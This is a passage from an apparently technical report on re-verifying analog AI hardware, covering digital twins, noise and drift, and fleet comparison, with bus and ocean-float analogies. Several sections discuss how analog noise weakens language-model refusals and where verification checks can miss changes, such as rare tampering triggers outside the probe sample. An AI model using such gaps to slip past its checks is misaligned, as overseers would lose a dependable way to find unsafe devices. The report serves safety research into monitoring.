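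Noise also limits the twin's accuracy. When the researchers gave the transistor circuit the same input twice, the outputs differed on average by over 5% of the largest output, mainly because the measuring equipment lost samples and made timing errors. Some of the twin's 5–10% error is therefore random variation that no twin could predict for a single run. To model noise, Wright and colleagues repeated the same input about 40 times, measured the spread of the outputs, and trained another network to predict it for new inputs. A verifier could use such predictions to set a separate tolerance for each probe, with a wider tolerance where the device is noisier.

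The circuit's response also changed over time. The researchers refitted its twin after every two rounds of training, partly to keep up with these changes. That is sensible during training, but a verifier who did the same would build into the twin the ageing that the check was supposed to find, as with refitted twins of phase-change chips.

These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from laboratory apparatus doing simple tasks. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a larger optical network with 10,000 parameters, trained using a wave simulation that its makers had corrected with measured data, but still describes the field as one of small laboratory demonstrations. It also argues that device stability is among the biggest obstacles to practical use, since drift and temperature changes harm both training and later operation.

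Several of the methods that Momeni and colleagues review need no digital twin. In Hamiltonian echo backpropagation, for example, one wave carries the signal and another carries the adjustable parameters through the same material. An operation that reverses the waves in time sends both back with an error signal added, and the parameter wave comes out corrected. Momeni and colleagues think that such physical methods might use as little as one ten-thousandth of the energy needed for training on ordinary AI processors, though nobody has shown that any of them works at the scale of backpropagation. If these methods succeed, training will no longer produce a twin, and anyone who wants one for re-verification will have to make it separately.

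### Readout and distillation

Engineers can build the digital twin by reading out the device's internal parameters, such as the resistance of every element, and putting them into a physical model. A good physical model should work for untested inputs, because the same physical laws apply to them. However, Momeni and colleagues warn that such models may leave out misalignments, manufacturing flaws and detector noise. Simulating a continuous material also requires dividing it into small cells, and the computation needed can grow exponentially as the device gets larger.

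The other approach is distillation, in which engineers give the device many inputs, record its outputs and train a digital model, called the student, to reproduce them. Hinton proposed distillation as the way to pass on what a mortal device has learned in the 2022 paper that introduced mortal computation. The student usually learns the device's full output, not just its top answer. If the device gives an image 70% for "cat", 25% for "fox" and 5% for everything else, the 25% helps the student learn what the device treats as similar.

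Wright and colleagues built their twins of the laser system and the circuit in essentially this way, one layer at a time. They typically recorded the outputs for about 10,000 random combinations of inputs and settings. According to the 2021 version, the best student for the laser system had layers of 100, 500, 1,000, 300 and 50 units. It therefore used about 865,000 weights to imitate one pass of a light pulse through a crystal.

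Ulmann and colleagues review a proof that an idealised analog computer, built from adders, multipliers and integrators, can compute exactly the same functions as a digital one. This is a mathematical reason to expect that an accurate twin exists. Some idealised analog machines seem able to do more, but the advantage disappears once their results have to hold up under small disturbances. This counts against a reading of mortal computation, raised by Kleiner, in which it goes beyond the limits of digital computation. But the proof doesn't show how to find the twin from measurements of a particular device.

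A digital twin may also run too slowly to be useful. Wright and colleagues estimated that realistic devices can run more than a million times faster than a digital simulation of their own physics. At that ratio, simulating one second of a device's work would take over 11 days, so a verifier could only make spot checks. A distilled student may be much faster because it does not have to simulate the physics step by step, but its answers to unfamiliar inputs are only extrapolations from its training sample.

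### Inputs missing from the sample

A student can agree with the device on every sampled input and still differ on others. A device with 100 inputs, each either high or low, has about 10^30 possible input combinations, so a sample of 10,000 covers almost none of them. On the rest, the student's answers depend on the pattern it happened to learn in training, while the device's answers depend on its physics. Wright and colleagues therefore claim very high accuracy for learned twins only on inputs that resemble the training data, and expect models based on physics to do better elsewhere.

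Testing the student on new inputs gives a limited statistical guarantee. If it agrees with the device on all 10,000 inputs chosen at random, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For a device that handles a million inputs a day, that still allows up to about 300 disagreements a day. The guarantee applies only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as those in the test.

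Purely random inputs can be especially uninformative. In the laser system, Wright and colleagues found that inputs close to random noise tended to give nearly the same featureless, triangular spectrum. A student could match the crystal on thousands of such inputs and still learn little about how the crystal responds to a spoken vowel or a handwritten digit.

The inputs that matter most for safety are likely to fall into these gaps because many of them are rare. Few users ask a language model for help with a weapon, and someone who tampers with a device would choose a trigger that ordinary use almost never produces. An input that occurs once in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Even if it does appear, training does little to correct an error on it, because getting one example in 10,000 wrong lowers the student's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Engineers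 can add more of the inputs they worry about, which helps with dangers they have already thought of. They could also train two students separately, search for inputs where the two disagree, and try those on the device. This would probably uncover some gaps, but not those both students share.

### The twin as a copy

A better student would reduce these gaps, but it might also remove a safety advantage of analog AI. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, describes a lecture at Oxford in which Hinton explained that digital AI worries him because thousands of identical models can each study different data and then share what they have learned. Analog devices that learned in place cannot do this. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) treats the loss of easy copying as a drawback accepted to save energy, but it could be a benefit for safety. Nobody could steal an analog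 model by downloading it, the model could not spread by copying itself to other computers, and many devices could not quickly pool their learning.

This argument doesn't apply to chips with written weights, because the file of weights is already a copy. It does apply to devices that learned in place, and keeping a full digital twin of one would undo most of the protection. The twin is an ordinary file, so people can copy it as often as they like and run it on any suitable computer. If it predicts the device's answer to every input, it can do the device's work. A cruder twin would leave some of the device's behaviour unchecked.

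The conflict between allowing verification and preventing theft is worse than a simple trade-off, because a twin can be accurate enough for a thief long before it is accurate enough to establish whether the device is safe. Suppose a device classifies 97% of images correctly and its twin gives the same answer as the device on 99% of all images. The twin is then right at least 96% of the time, which would satisfy most thieves. But the 1% of images on which the two disagree might include every dangerous input, so the twin could still be inadequate for a verifier.

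One reply is to keep a twin that covers only the probe set. The simplest version is a table of the device's outputs for, say, 1,000 fixed inputs, which nobody can use to classify a new image. But such a table is just a baseline snapshot, and it leaves the device's behaviour on all other inputs unchecked. A much larger table would also start to lose its safety advantage, because someone could use the input-output pairs to train a student model. About 10,000 pairs were enough to do this for the small laser system. A large model would need far more, so a table of that size would reveal relatively little about it.

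Engineers could also build a narrower twin that predicts only one kind of behaviour. For a language model, the twin might predict whether the device will refuse a request, but not what it will write if it agrees. A thief who stole this twin would gain little of the device's ability. Comparing the device with the twin could still reveal that the device had started to accept requests it used to refuse, but not that its answers had become worse.

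If the checks require a full twin, its owners can restrict access to it. They might keep it encrypted on a computer with no network connection and run it only during checks, perhaps with two organisations each holding half of the key. This is safer than putting the same model on thousands of servers, but the protection then comes from the people guarding the file, as it does for any digital model, rather than from the physics of the device. A physical simulation that runs a million times slower than the device would be less attractive to steal, although someone could still use it to train a faster student model.

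How much keeping a twin adds to the risk of copying also depends on who can use the device. Anyone who can send it enough inputs and record its full outputs can train a student model to imitate it without the owner's help. If the device serves the public, not keeping a twin may therefore only delay a determined copier, while leaving the verifier without a reference. The argument against keeping a twin is stronger when few people can query the device, especially if it reports only its top answer and its operators limit the number of requests.

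## Language models with analog noise: how much sibling devices differ

Comparing a device with its siblings requires no digital twin, so nobody has to guard a file that amounts to a copy of the model. But the verifier needs to know how much siblings in good condition normally differ, because a narrower tolerance would cause constant false alarms. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) gives useful figures for language models, although the paper is about accuracy, not re-verification.

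### Ten simulated siblings

The researchers, from IBM and ETH Zurich, used two small digital models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They simulated the programming noise of a phase-change chip with 64 cores by adding a random error to every weight. The errors averaged zero, and their standard deviation followed a curve fitted to measurements of the chip:

σ = 0.0000123w³ − 0.00306w² + 0.245w + 2.11

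Here w is the size of the weight, and both w and σ are percentages of the largest weight. The largest weights are typically off by about 8% of their value. A weight one-tenth as large has a smaller absolute error, but that error is about 43% of the weight's value.

A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the errors. Büchel and colleagues repeated each noisy test with ten seeds. Each seed can stand for one simulated sibling, with the same intended weights as the others but different programming errors. The researchers ran none of these models on analog hardware. Physical siblings would also differ in stuck cells, converter calibration and temperature, so they might well differ more than the simulated ones.

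The researchers also made a noise-trained version of each model. They used the original model to generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate its outputs on that text while adding random noise to the copy's weights. After every training step, they also clipped unusually large weights. This lets the other weights use more of the chip's conductance range, where errors are proportionally smaller. In a separate comparison, clipping raised average accuracy under noise by 2.5 percentage points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5 points.

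The researchers measured safety with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). GPT-4 judged whether each response complied, refused or partly refused. The table also includes results for school mathematics problems and a test of whether the model follows every instruction in a prompt. Each cell gives the percentage without noise, then the mean and standard deviation across the simulated siblings.

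| Test | Phi-3, unmodified | Phi-3, noise-trained | Llama, unmodified | Llama, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 82.0 → 73.3 ± 6.7 | 81.5 → 80.7 ± 2.5 | 77.0 → 79.1 ± 8.7 | 88.5 → 87.5 ± 2.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 18.4 → 11.4 ± 4.4 | 16.0 → 16.5 ± 3.1 | 8.0 → 11.4 ± 4.1 | 16.4 → 16.7 ± 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 79.9 → 58.5 ± 8.1 | 76.2 → 71.4 ± 1.0 | 45.8 → 22.6 ± 1.7 | 36.3 → 30.8 ± 1.4 |
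| All instructions followed | 51.9 → 44.8 ± 3.4 | 48.6 → 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.5 → 37.7 ± 3.7 | 43.8 → 41.6 ± 2.4 |

The noise-trained models also ran with simulated 8-bit converters, which made their test slightly harder. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, so they measure how much devices differ, not how precisely the researchers know the average.

### Typical and acceptable devices

A Phi-3 device that refuses 73% of the harmful prompts is almost exactly typical of its siblings but nine percentage points below its digital original. Comparing it with the siblings cannot reveal this loss, because programming noise has made the whole fleet more permissive. Nor can the comparison determine whether 73% is acceptable, so whoever runs the devices has to decide that separately.

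A device that refuses 62% is harder to judge. It refuses 124 of the 200 harmful prompts and the original refuses 164, a difference of 20 percentage points. But it is only 1.7 standard deviations below the sibling mean, so it would pass the many alarm rules that require a difference of two or three. If the siblings' scores follow a normal distribution, about one sound device in 20 refuses this few prompts. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the device has changed since programming. It may be a poor device that has been this permissive since the first day.

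Noise training makes the same check much more sensitive. With the alarm set two standard deviations below each fleet's mean, the lowest passing score is 59.9% for the unmodified fleet and 75.7% for the noise-trained one. If damage lowers a typical device's refusal rate by ten points, the unmodified device drops to 63.3% and still passes, while the noise-trained device drops to 70.7% and fails. The expected rate of false alarms is the same in both fleets because each limit is the same number of standard deviations below the mean.

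Ten siblings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The usual formula gives a 95% range of about 4.6 to 12.2 points for the unmodified devices and 1.7 to 4.5 for the noise-trained ones. The improvement is probably real, but a careful verifier would widen both tolerances, lowering the limits to about 57% and 75%.

A larger probe set would help the noise-trained fleet more than the unmodified one. If programming noise changed each answer independently, the scores of unmodified Phi-3 devices on 200 prompts would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.733 × 0.267 / 200), or 3.1 points. The measured figure is more than twice that, so some devices seem to refuse more often in general, and adding prompts will not remove that difference. For the noise-trained devices, the same calculation gives at most 2.8 points, against a measured 2.5, so chance differences on individual prompts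 could explain all of the variation. In that case, ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8 points and allow a much tighter tolerance.

The simulation may also exaggerate the differences between unmodified devices. Real chips divide large weight matrices among many small crossbars, each of which can use its full conductance range. When Büchel and colleagues simulated crossbars of 512 × 512 cells, the mathematics score of unmodified Phi-3 rose from 58.5 ± 8.1% to 65.1 ± 4.6%. They did not repeat the refusal test with this layout. The result suggests that a tolerance should come from siblings that hold the weights in the same layout, since devices with identical weights in different layouts can respond differently to noise.

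Noise training changes the model's behaviour as well as its tolerance for errors. Without noise, the noise-trained Llama refuses 88.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77.0% for the model it learned from, and it refuses twice as many harmless ones. A verifier who kept only the older model as a reference would judge every properly working noise-trained device too cautious by about ten percentage points. The reference should therefore be the file that the makers wrote to the chips.

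### Close agreement on a poor result

Sibling devices can differ little even when all of them perform badly. Noise halved unmodified Llama's mathematics score, but the standard deviation across devices was only 1.7 points, so fleet consensus would pass nearly all of them. The same model's refusal rate varied much more across devices, although its average rose only from 77.0% to 79.1%, less than the statistical uncertainty of about 2.7 points. With a standard deviation of 8.7 points, about one device in six would refuse fewer than 70.4% of harmful prompts, so a report giving only the fleet average would hide the devices that most need attention.

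Büchel and colleagues include a more extreme example, a version of Phi-3 compressed to 4-bit weights with the SpinQuant method. Its simulated siblings scored 25.1 ± 0.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where guessing scores 25.7%. Their scores were close together because the noise had reduced them all to guessing.

The researchers also multiplied the programming noise for unmodified Phi-3 by 1.5 and by 2. Its average score on nine tests fell from 62.9% to 50.1% and then 33.6%, while the standard deviation rose from 2.6 to 7.0 points and then fell to 5.0. A growing spread in scores between devices could therefore be an early sign of trouble in an ageing fleet, but a later narrowing does not necessarily mean the devices have recovered.

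An appendix adds read noise and conductance drift and simulates Phi-3 over a year. On medical examination questions, the unmodified version scored 43.5 ± 0.8% one minute after programming and 29.3 ± 1.1% after a year. The fleet lost about 14 points, but the siblings still agreed closely. If one sibling kept its original score, it would be almost 13 standard deviations above the others, and a verifier who relied on fleet consensus would flag it even though it was the only device that had not aged.

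The siblings' scores on school science questions also grew further apart. The unmodified version fell from 82.4 ± 0.6% to 58.9 ± 3.8%, and the noise-trained version from 83.4 ± 0.1% to 68.6 ± 1.2%. A tolerance set from new devices would reject many normally aged ones, so the verifier needs siblings of the same age or a good model of how their differences grow. The appendix does not cover refusals, so it doesn't show whether a year of drift would make these models more or less likely to refuse.

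### Which behaviours to compare

Noise lowered unmodified Phi-3's mathematics score by 21 points but its refusal rate on harmful prompts by only nine. Llama's mathematics score fell by 23 points, while its average refusal rate hardly changed. A score in one area is therefore a poor guide to the score in the other. The published averages do not show whether the devices that refused least were also the worst at mathematics.

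Even the refusal score needs careful interpretation, because GPT-4 can label a meaningless response a partial refusal, and partial refusals don't count as refusals of harmful prompts. A lower score might therefore reflect more nonsense rather than more harmful answers. For harmless prompts, anything short of full compliance counts as a refusal, so more nonsense would raise the refusal rate. Phi-3's rate instead fell from 18.4% to 11.4%, so the noise seems to have made the model more willing to answer both kinds of prompts.

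The verifier should also keep the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separate. The gap between them measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and for Phi-3 it fell only from 63.6 to 61.9 points. A verifier who tracked only the gap would have missed most of the fall in refusals of harmful prompts.

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to a model's activations, the intermediate values computed in each layer, and reported that safety behaviour was more fragile than reasoning. The noise changed every time the model ran, so it resembles read noise more than programming noise. The experiment therefore shows how a single device with fluctuating errors might behave, but not how siblings with fixed errors would differ.

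Shahani and Scheutz gave open models from several developers a set of harmful instructions and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the responses. In most of the models, noise significantly increased harmful outputs, by up to 27%. Qwen2.5 was an exception and went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty responses. They suspect that its refusals were more robust because reinforcement learning had rewarded it for harmless answers, but they did not test this. Mistral 7B already gave harmful outputs to 70% of the prompts without noise, so it had little refusal behaviour to lose. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

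The noise level for each model was chosen to change the results significantly but leave the text readable. The experiment therefore shows that noise can weaken refusals while a model still writes fluently, but not how often a real chip would reach that level of noise.

The evidence that reasoning survives is weaker. It comes from one model, a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The model solved four problems without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at the three lowest noise levels, and 0.8 to 1.8 at the three highest. With noise, its solutions mostly kept a sensible structure but contained more arithmetic errors. Even without noise, this model gave harmful outputs to 71% of the harmful instructions, so the experiment does not show refusals failing while reasoning survives in the same model.

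Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured both kinds of behaviour in Llama-3-8B. In one test they added noise to the weights, and in another they rounded the weights to 4 bits. The added noise is closer to programming noise than the rounding is. General ability in the table is average accuracy on 11 tasks. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to two automated judges.

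| Change to the model | General ability | Harmful answers, HarmBench judge | Harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weakest weight noise | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

General ability fell along with safety, so these results don't show that noise damages only refusals. But the model had nearly the same general ability under the weakest noise as after rounding, while rounding produced many more harmful answers according to either judge. Two devices with these two kinds of error would get nearly the same score on an ability test, so the verifier needs a separate reference score and tolerance for each behaviour that matters.

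The judge is also part of the reference. Under the strongest noise, harmful answers rose by six points according to one judge's scores and 14 according to the other's. A verifier who changed judges between checks could mistake that difference for a change in the device. The verifier can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the judge, or by keeping the old responses so that a new judge can score them along with the new ones. The problem can arise with any judge that runs as an online service, because its provider may update or withdraw it.

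Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals more resistant to noise. They first gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which reduced harmful answers under the strongest weight noise from 16.7% to 12.0%, as scored by the HarmBench judge. They then tried small weight shifts in a random direction and its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever had the lower safety loss. Repeating this in the most sensitive layers reduced the figure to 10.7%. This last gain is small, and the results do not show whether the treatment also makes siblings more alike. If it does, it would allow a tighter tolerance for refusals, as noise training did for Phi-3.

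### Siblings trained separately

All these simulated siblings had the same intended weights, so any difference in their behaviour came from the hardware. Devices trained in place also differ in what they have learned, because training adapts each one to its own flaws. Two of them may answer the same question differently even when both work properly.

Büchel and colleagues provide a limited test of this with RoBERTa, an older language model. They trained it on each of eight language tasks with five seeds, then tested each resulting model with five samples of analog noise. On a task with 393,000 training examples, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 86.5 ± 0.2%. On a grammar task with fewer than 9,000 examples, the score was 51.7 ± 2.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The ± values are standard deviations, which could reflect differences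 in training, analog noise or both. More training data may make siblings more alike, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring. All the RoBERTa models started from the same general model, so devices trained entirely in place would probably differ more.

Two models with similar scores can also disagree on many questions. The first task has 9,800 test questions, so two models with 86.5% accuracy each get about 1,320 wrong. They could disagree on anywhere from none of the questions, if they make the same mistakes, to about 27% of them, if they make entirely different ones. A verifier can't tell from the scores where in that range the two models fall, and so has to compare their answers one by one.

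The normal rate of disagreement is easiest to measure while the devices are new. Suppose two separately trained devices give different answers to 8% of the probes at first and 20% a year later. At least one has probably changed, but the comparison cannot show which.

Some disagreements are unacceptable whatever their cause. If nine devices refuse a plainly dangerous request and the tenth answers it, the tenth may have learned to do so in a normal training run, but its answer is still dangerous. The probe set should include questions with required answers, where any disagreement counts against a device, and open questions, where only an unusual rate of disagreement does.

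Checking devices against the required answers also shows when they are becoming more alike as they get worse. Shahani and Scheutz trained several versions of Google's Gemma 2B on school mathematics, varying the number of examples and the number of passes through them. The versions with more training did better at first, but under strong noise all of them fell to about the same level. Someone looking only at the differences between their scores would have thought the versions were becoming more consistent.

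## City buses and ocean floats: comparing one device with its fleet

The simulated siblings of Phi-3 and Llama differed only in the ways the researchers had chosen to simulate. Devices in service also have different users, repairs and manufacturing histories. Two fleets outside AI show how well comparison with siblings works under these conditions: 19 city buses in Sweden, and the thousands of drifting floats that the international Argo programme uses to measure the ocean.

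### Finding the odd bus

Bus makers cannot afford to design a detector for every possible fault. Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, describe consensus self-organising models (COSMO), a method that needs no list of faults. They tested it on 19 buses in ordinary traffic from August 2011 to August 2015, recording more than 100 signals once a second. Each bus drove about 100,000 km a year.

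The method first condenses a day of readings from one signal into a short summary, such as a histogram. A histogram for the dashboard's coolant gauge shows the share of the day that the needle spent in each part of the scale. On a healthy bus, the needle is in the middle most of the time. The researchers preferred signals like this, whose readings cluster around a few values and change little from day to day, because an erratic signal would hide a fault.

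A central server then calculates the distance between every two histograms, P and Q:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ (√P_i − √Q_i)² )

Here P_i and Q_i are the shares of the day that the two signals spent in range i. The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If one needle spends 90% of the day in the middle and 10% below it, and another spends half the day in each range, the distance is about 0.32.

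A week of data from 19 buses gives up to 133 daily histograms. To test one bus, the server sets that bus's histograms aside and finds the most central of the rest, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The tested bus's score for a day, z, is the fraction of the other buses' histograms that lie further from this centre than its own histogram for that day. An ordinary bus's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an odd bus keeps scoring close to 0.

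The alarm depends on the average score over 30 days. A single score of 0.25 means little, since a quarter of an ordinary bus's days score lower. An average of 0.25 over 30 independent days would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The researchers first set the alarm threshold at one in 100,000, then loosened it for a fair comparison with another method, so that the highest 10% of deviations counted as significant.

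### Faults found, missed and imagined

With the looser threshold, the coolant gauge deviated significantly on 16 of the 19 buses at some point in the four years. Maintenance records explained at least five cases with certainty. Four of these were cooling fans stuck at full speed, which uses 5–6% of the engine's power. Nobody had designed a detector for this fault. One bus was already deviating when the study began. The operator and the manufacturer's engineers could not explain it, and the researchers suspected a bug in their data until a workshop replaced a control unit and the deviation disappeared. Liquid had leaked into the unit and caused a short circuit.

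COSMO could also show that a repair had failed. Another bus had an abnormal exhaust temperature for six months before one of its engine cylinders jammed, putting it out of service for about 30 days. Two months before the breakdown, a workshop had sensibly responded to the symptoms by repairing the charge air cooler, but the deviation continued. The same comparison could show whether recalibrating an analog chip had worked.

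In failing exhaust sensors, the average reading stayed the same while the range of readings narrowed. Comparing averages would have missed this, so a verifier of analog AI devices should also compare how widely their outputs vary.

The method did much worse with air compressors. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues call its overall accuracy for them "quite poor". Workshops replaced several compressors that had shown no deviation. Most of these replacements were preventive, so the old parts may have been sound, but two followed failures on the road. One bus had its compressor replaced twice in six months, though its air pressure never deviated.

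Workshop visits often caused false alarms. One bus spent 27 days in maintenance in January, mostly indoors, while the rest of the fleet drove through a Swedish winter. Its coolant gauge readings deviated strongly from the fleet's because the building was warm. Because the alarm uses a 30-day average, it can persist for weeks after a bus returns to normal service. Some buses began to deviate just after they received a new compressor, possibly because the new part was stronger than the worn ones in the rest of the fleet.

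Byttner, Rögnvaldsson and Svensson (2008), in *Self-organized Modeling for Vehicle Fleet Based Fault Detection*, had already warned that a deviation points to a fault only if nothing else, such as a different driving style, explains it. In the later trial, one bus repeatedly ran colder than the others in winter, and no repair to its cooling system explained why. It also spent more time in neutral gear, so how people used it may have been the cause.

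Nobody can calculate a reliable false alarm rate from this trial, because repair records were sometimes missing or months out of date and the researchers had to judge which repairs could explain a deviation. At the original threshold, they expected less than one false alarm per signal in ten years across the whole fleet. That calculation assumed that healthy buses all behaved alike and that each day was independent of the last, but long stays in the workshop violate both assumptions.

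The trial also included a method that compares each bus mainly with its own past, calibrated on the first 200 days. It raised alarms on one bus after another in winter, because cold weather was unlike much of the calibration period, and it missed the runaway fan on two buses. COSMO mostly avoided the winter alarms because all the buses became colder together. Comparing buses with one another cancels any change they share, which helped here but would also have hidden a fault that developed in every bus at once.

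### Checking a float nobody can recover

Argo faced a similar problem. Its floats sink to a depth of about 2,000 metres, then measure temperature, pressure and electrical conductivity as they rise, and send the results by satellite. A computer calculates the salinity from the three measurements. Argo aims to measure salinity to within 0.01 on a scale where ordinary seawater is about 35, so an error of one part in 3,500 matters. Crews rarely recover a float, so laboratories can seldom recalibrate one.

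Two sound floats in different parts of the ocean should give different readings, so analysts cannot simply compare each float with the fleet average. Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023), in *Argo salinity*, describe how they estimate what a particular float should have measured:

1. They collect trusted measurements made near the float's path.
2. They interpolate between these to estimate the salinity at each of the float's positions. They do this for water of a given temperature and not at a given depth, because layers of water move up and down.
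3. They choose the ten temperatures at which salinity varies least, usually in deep water that changes slowly.
4. They fit the float's readings to the estimates and smooth the result over many profiles, so that a passing current does not look like a fault.
5. An expert decides whether any remaining trend comes from the sensor or the ocean, then corrects the data, leaves them alone or marks them as bad.

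The trusted measurements come from research ships and from floats whose data analysts have judged accurate without correction. The reference is therefore partly fleet consensus and partly a source outside the fleet. Analysts need a long series of readings to recognise a drift, so corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurements. *Argo Data 1999-2019* describes two faster checks that run in the meantime. One looks for readings inconsistent with those from nearby floats, and the other, introduced in 2019, compares readings with the historical range.

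### A batch that drifted salty

This system faced a severe test starting in 2015, when an unusual number of conductivity cells from Sea-Bird, the main supplier of Argo's salinity sensors, began to give salinity readings that were too high. Argo (2018) warned that many cells with serial numbers 6000 to 7100 had developed errors above 0.01 within two years of deployment, and estimated that about 25% of the profiles then arriving might be affected. In some batches, according to Argo (2021), more than half the cells had drifted by the end of their second year.

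Wong and colleagues report that about 90% of the drifts analysts could correct, towards either higher or lower salinity, were below 0.03. Sensors that drifted by more than 0.05 usually showed damage that no correction could repair. Ishikawa et al. (2024) report abrupt, large drifts in about 15% of floats deployed after 2015.

People found the problem by examining the data, not through factory tests. In a preliminary note, Sea-Bird (2018) credited the oceanographer Susan Wijffels with identifying the drift. The company had not seen anything similar in other products that customers returned for calibration. It suspected the urethane around the cell, although it believed it had solved an earlier problem with that material in 2014. Wong and colleagues later named early deterioration of the encapsulant as one known cause, but said that most physical causes of salty drift were still unknown.

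Laboratory checks before deployment could not have caught a fault that took months to appear. *Argo Data 1999-2019* also describes a test at the University of Washington that used a reference sensor of the same design, which Sea-Bird calibrated regularly. This test can find a single bad sensor, but it is less suited to finding a design flaw, because the reference sensor may have the same flaw.

Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing process at the end of 2018, and fewer new cells drifted in their first year. Analysis of floats already at sea then revealed another bad batch, which included sensors not yet deployed. Euro-Argo's *A "do not deploy" directive from Sea-Bird* reproduces the company's instruction not to use undeployed sensors built in 2018 with serial numbers 10482 to 11252.

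### False salt in the global average

The check on individual floats worked because analysts could compare readings from the faulty cells with readings from ships and working floats. Researchers who averaged the uncorrected data did not have that check. Wong and colleagues describe a comparison of five global salinity products in which four showed a false rise in salinity after 2015, while the fifth, which had stricter quality control, did not.

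Averaging greatly reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If 4,000 floats have independent errors of about 0.01, the error of their average is about 0.00016. If a quarter of them read 0.02 too high, the average is 0.005 too high, which is about 30 times as much. Adding more floats with the same proportion of faulty ones would not reduce this error.

This error also affected estimates of sea level. Some satellites measure the total rise with radar, and others measure the mass of added water through its gravity. Argo data show how much the water has expanded or contracted. The effects of added water and of expansion or contraction should add up to the total. Salt makes water denser, so salinity readings that are too high make the ocean appear to contract. By the usual formula, readings 0.001 too high throughout the top 2,000 metres would lower the calculated sea level by about 1.5 mm,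 while the real sea level rises by about 4 mm a year. *Contributions of altimetry and Argo to non‐closure* attributes about 40% of the mismatch since 2016 to salinity errors.

A physical argument helped identify the error without any trusted sensor. *Closing the global mean sea level budget* (Barnoud, Cazenave and colleagues, 2021) points out that changes in salinity should have almost no effect on sea level averaged over the whole ocean. The Argo data seemed to show a substantial effect, so something was wrong with them. Using only the temperature data, on which all the available products agreed, reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it. *Global mean ocean mass budget* (Barnoud et al., 2023) still describes part of it as unexplained.

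The corrected data are much better, though their exact accuracy is hard to establish. Wong and colleagues compared them with measurements from ships and found an average difference of −0.0003, with a standard deviation of 0.017. But only about 20% of the profiles had a ship measurement within three degrees and 15 years, and analysts had already used the same collection of ship data to make the corrections. A small, constant error is also harder to recognise than a strong drift. Argo keeps every raw reading alongside the corrected one, so analysts can redo the corrections when they have better reference data.

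### Conditions for a useful consensus

The two fleets suggest four conditions for fleet consensus. There must be enough siblings to show the normal range, they must be similar in age and use, most must be healthy, and their faults must have independent causes. Similarity and independence are hard to achieve together. Devices made in the same factory in the same month behave alike, which makes them easy to compare but also means they may all fail together.

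*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a review of maintenance research, describes a method that compares machines with peers of similar maintenance history, use and expected behaviour. This is partly easier for analog AI devices than it was for the buses, because a verifier can give every device the same probe set at the same temperature. Differences between users therefore do not affect the test directly, but they can still affect the result through wear. A device that has run hot for two years may have drifted further than one that was mostly idle.

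COSMO would need a change before it could be used on these devices. It assumes that all healthy members of a fleet behave alike on average, but programming noise gives each analog device its own fixed errors. A healthy device that is always further from the centre than 90% of the other devices would score about 0.1 at every check, and averaging 30 checks would make a false alarm almost certain. The verifier could instead measure how far each device has moved relative to the fleet since its first check, which requires a baseline snapshot of every device.

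Comparing a device with its siblings works only if most of them are healthy, and the comparison can fail to reveal when they aren't. If 11 of 20 sensors in one batch read 0.03 too high, the median is also 0.03 too high, and the nine sound sensors appear faulty. Argo avoided this error by comparing float readings with measurements from ships and with floats from earlier production batches. A fleet of AI devices bought in one order would have no earlier batches to compare with.

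Independence is the hardest condition to meet when devices share a wafer (the disc from which a factory cuts many chips), a version of the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and a training set. Suppose each of ten devices has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that six or more fail is about three in a million. If there is also a 2% chance that the wafer has a defect that ruins most of its chips, such a defect is several thousand times more likely than six or more independent failures. Agreement among the ten devices then adds very little to the verifier's confidence, which depends almost entirely on how likely the wafer is to be sound.

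Even moderate correlation limits what extra siblings can add. If the errors of any two devices have a correlation ρ, the average of n devices estimates the intended value as well as this number of independent devices would:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred devices provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more devices can never raise that figure above five. The verifier would learn more from adding a few devices made elsewhere than from adding another hundred from the same production line.

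A firmware update that miscalculates the correction for conductance drift would abruptly shift the outputs of every device that installs it. Owners could install updates on half the fleet first and compare the two halves for a few weeks. Argo's early floats show that a shared system separate from the sensors can also cause faults across a fleet. The floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending data through an older satellite service, and contamination at the surface could make their salinity readings too low. In 2001 and 2002, about 28% of profiles had a correctable drift toward low salinity. A newer service reduced the time at the surface to about half an hour, and the problem became less common.

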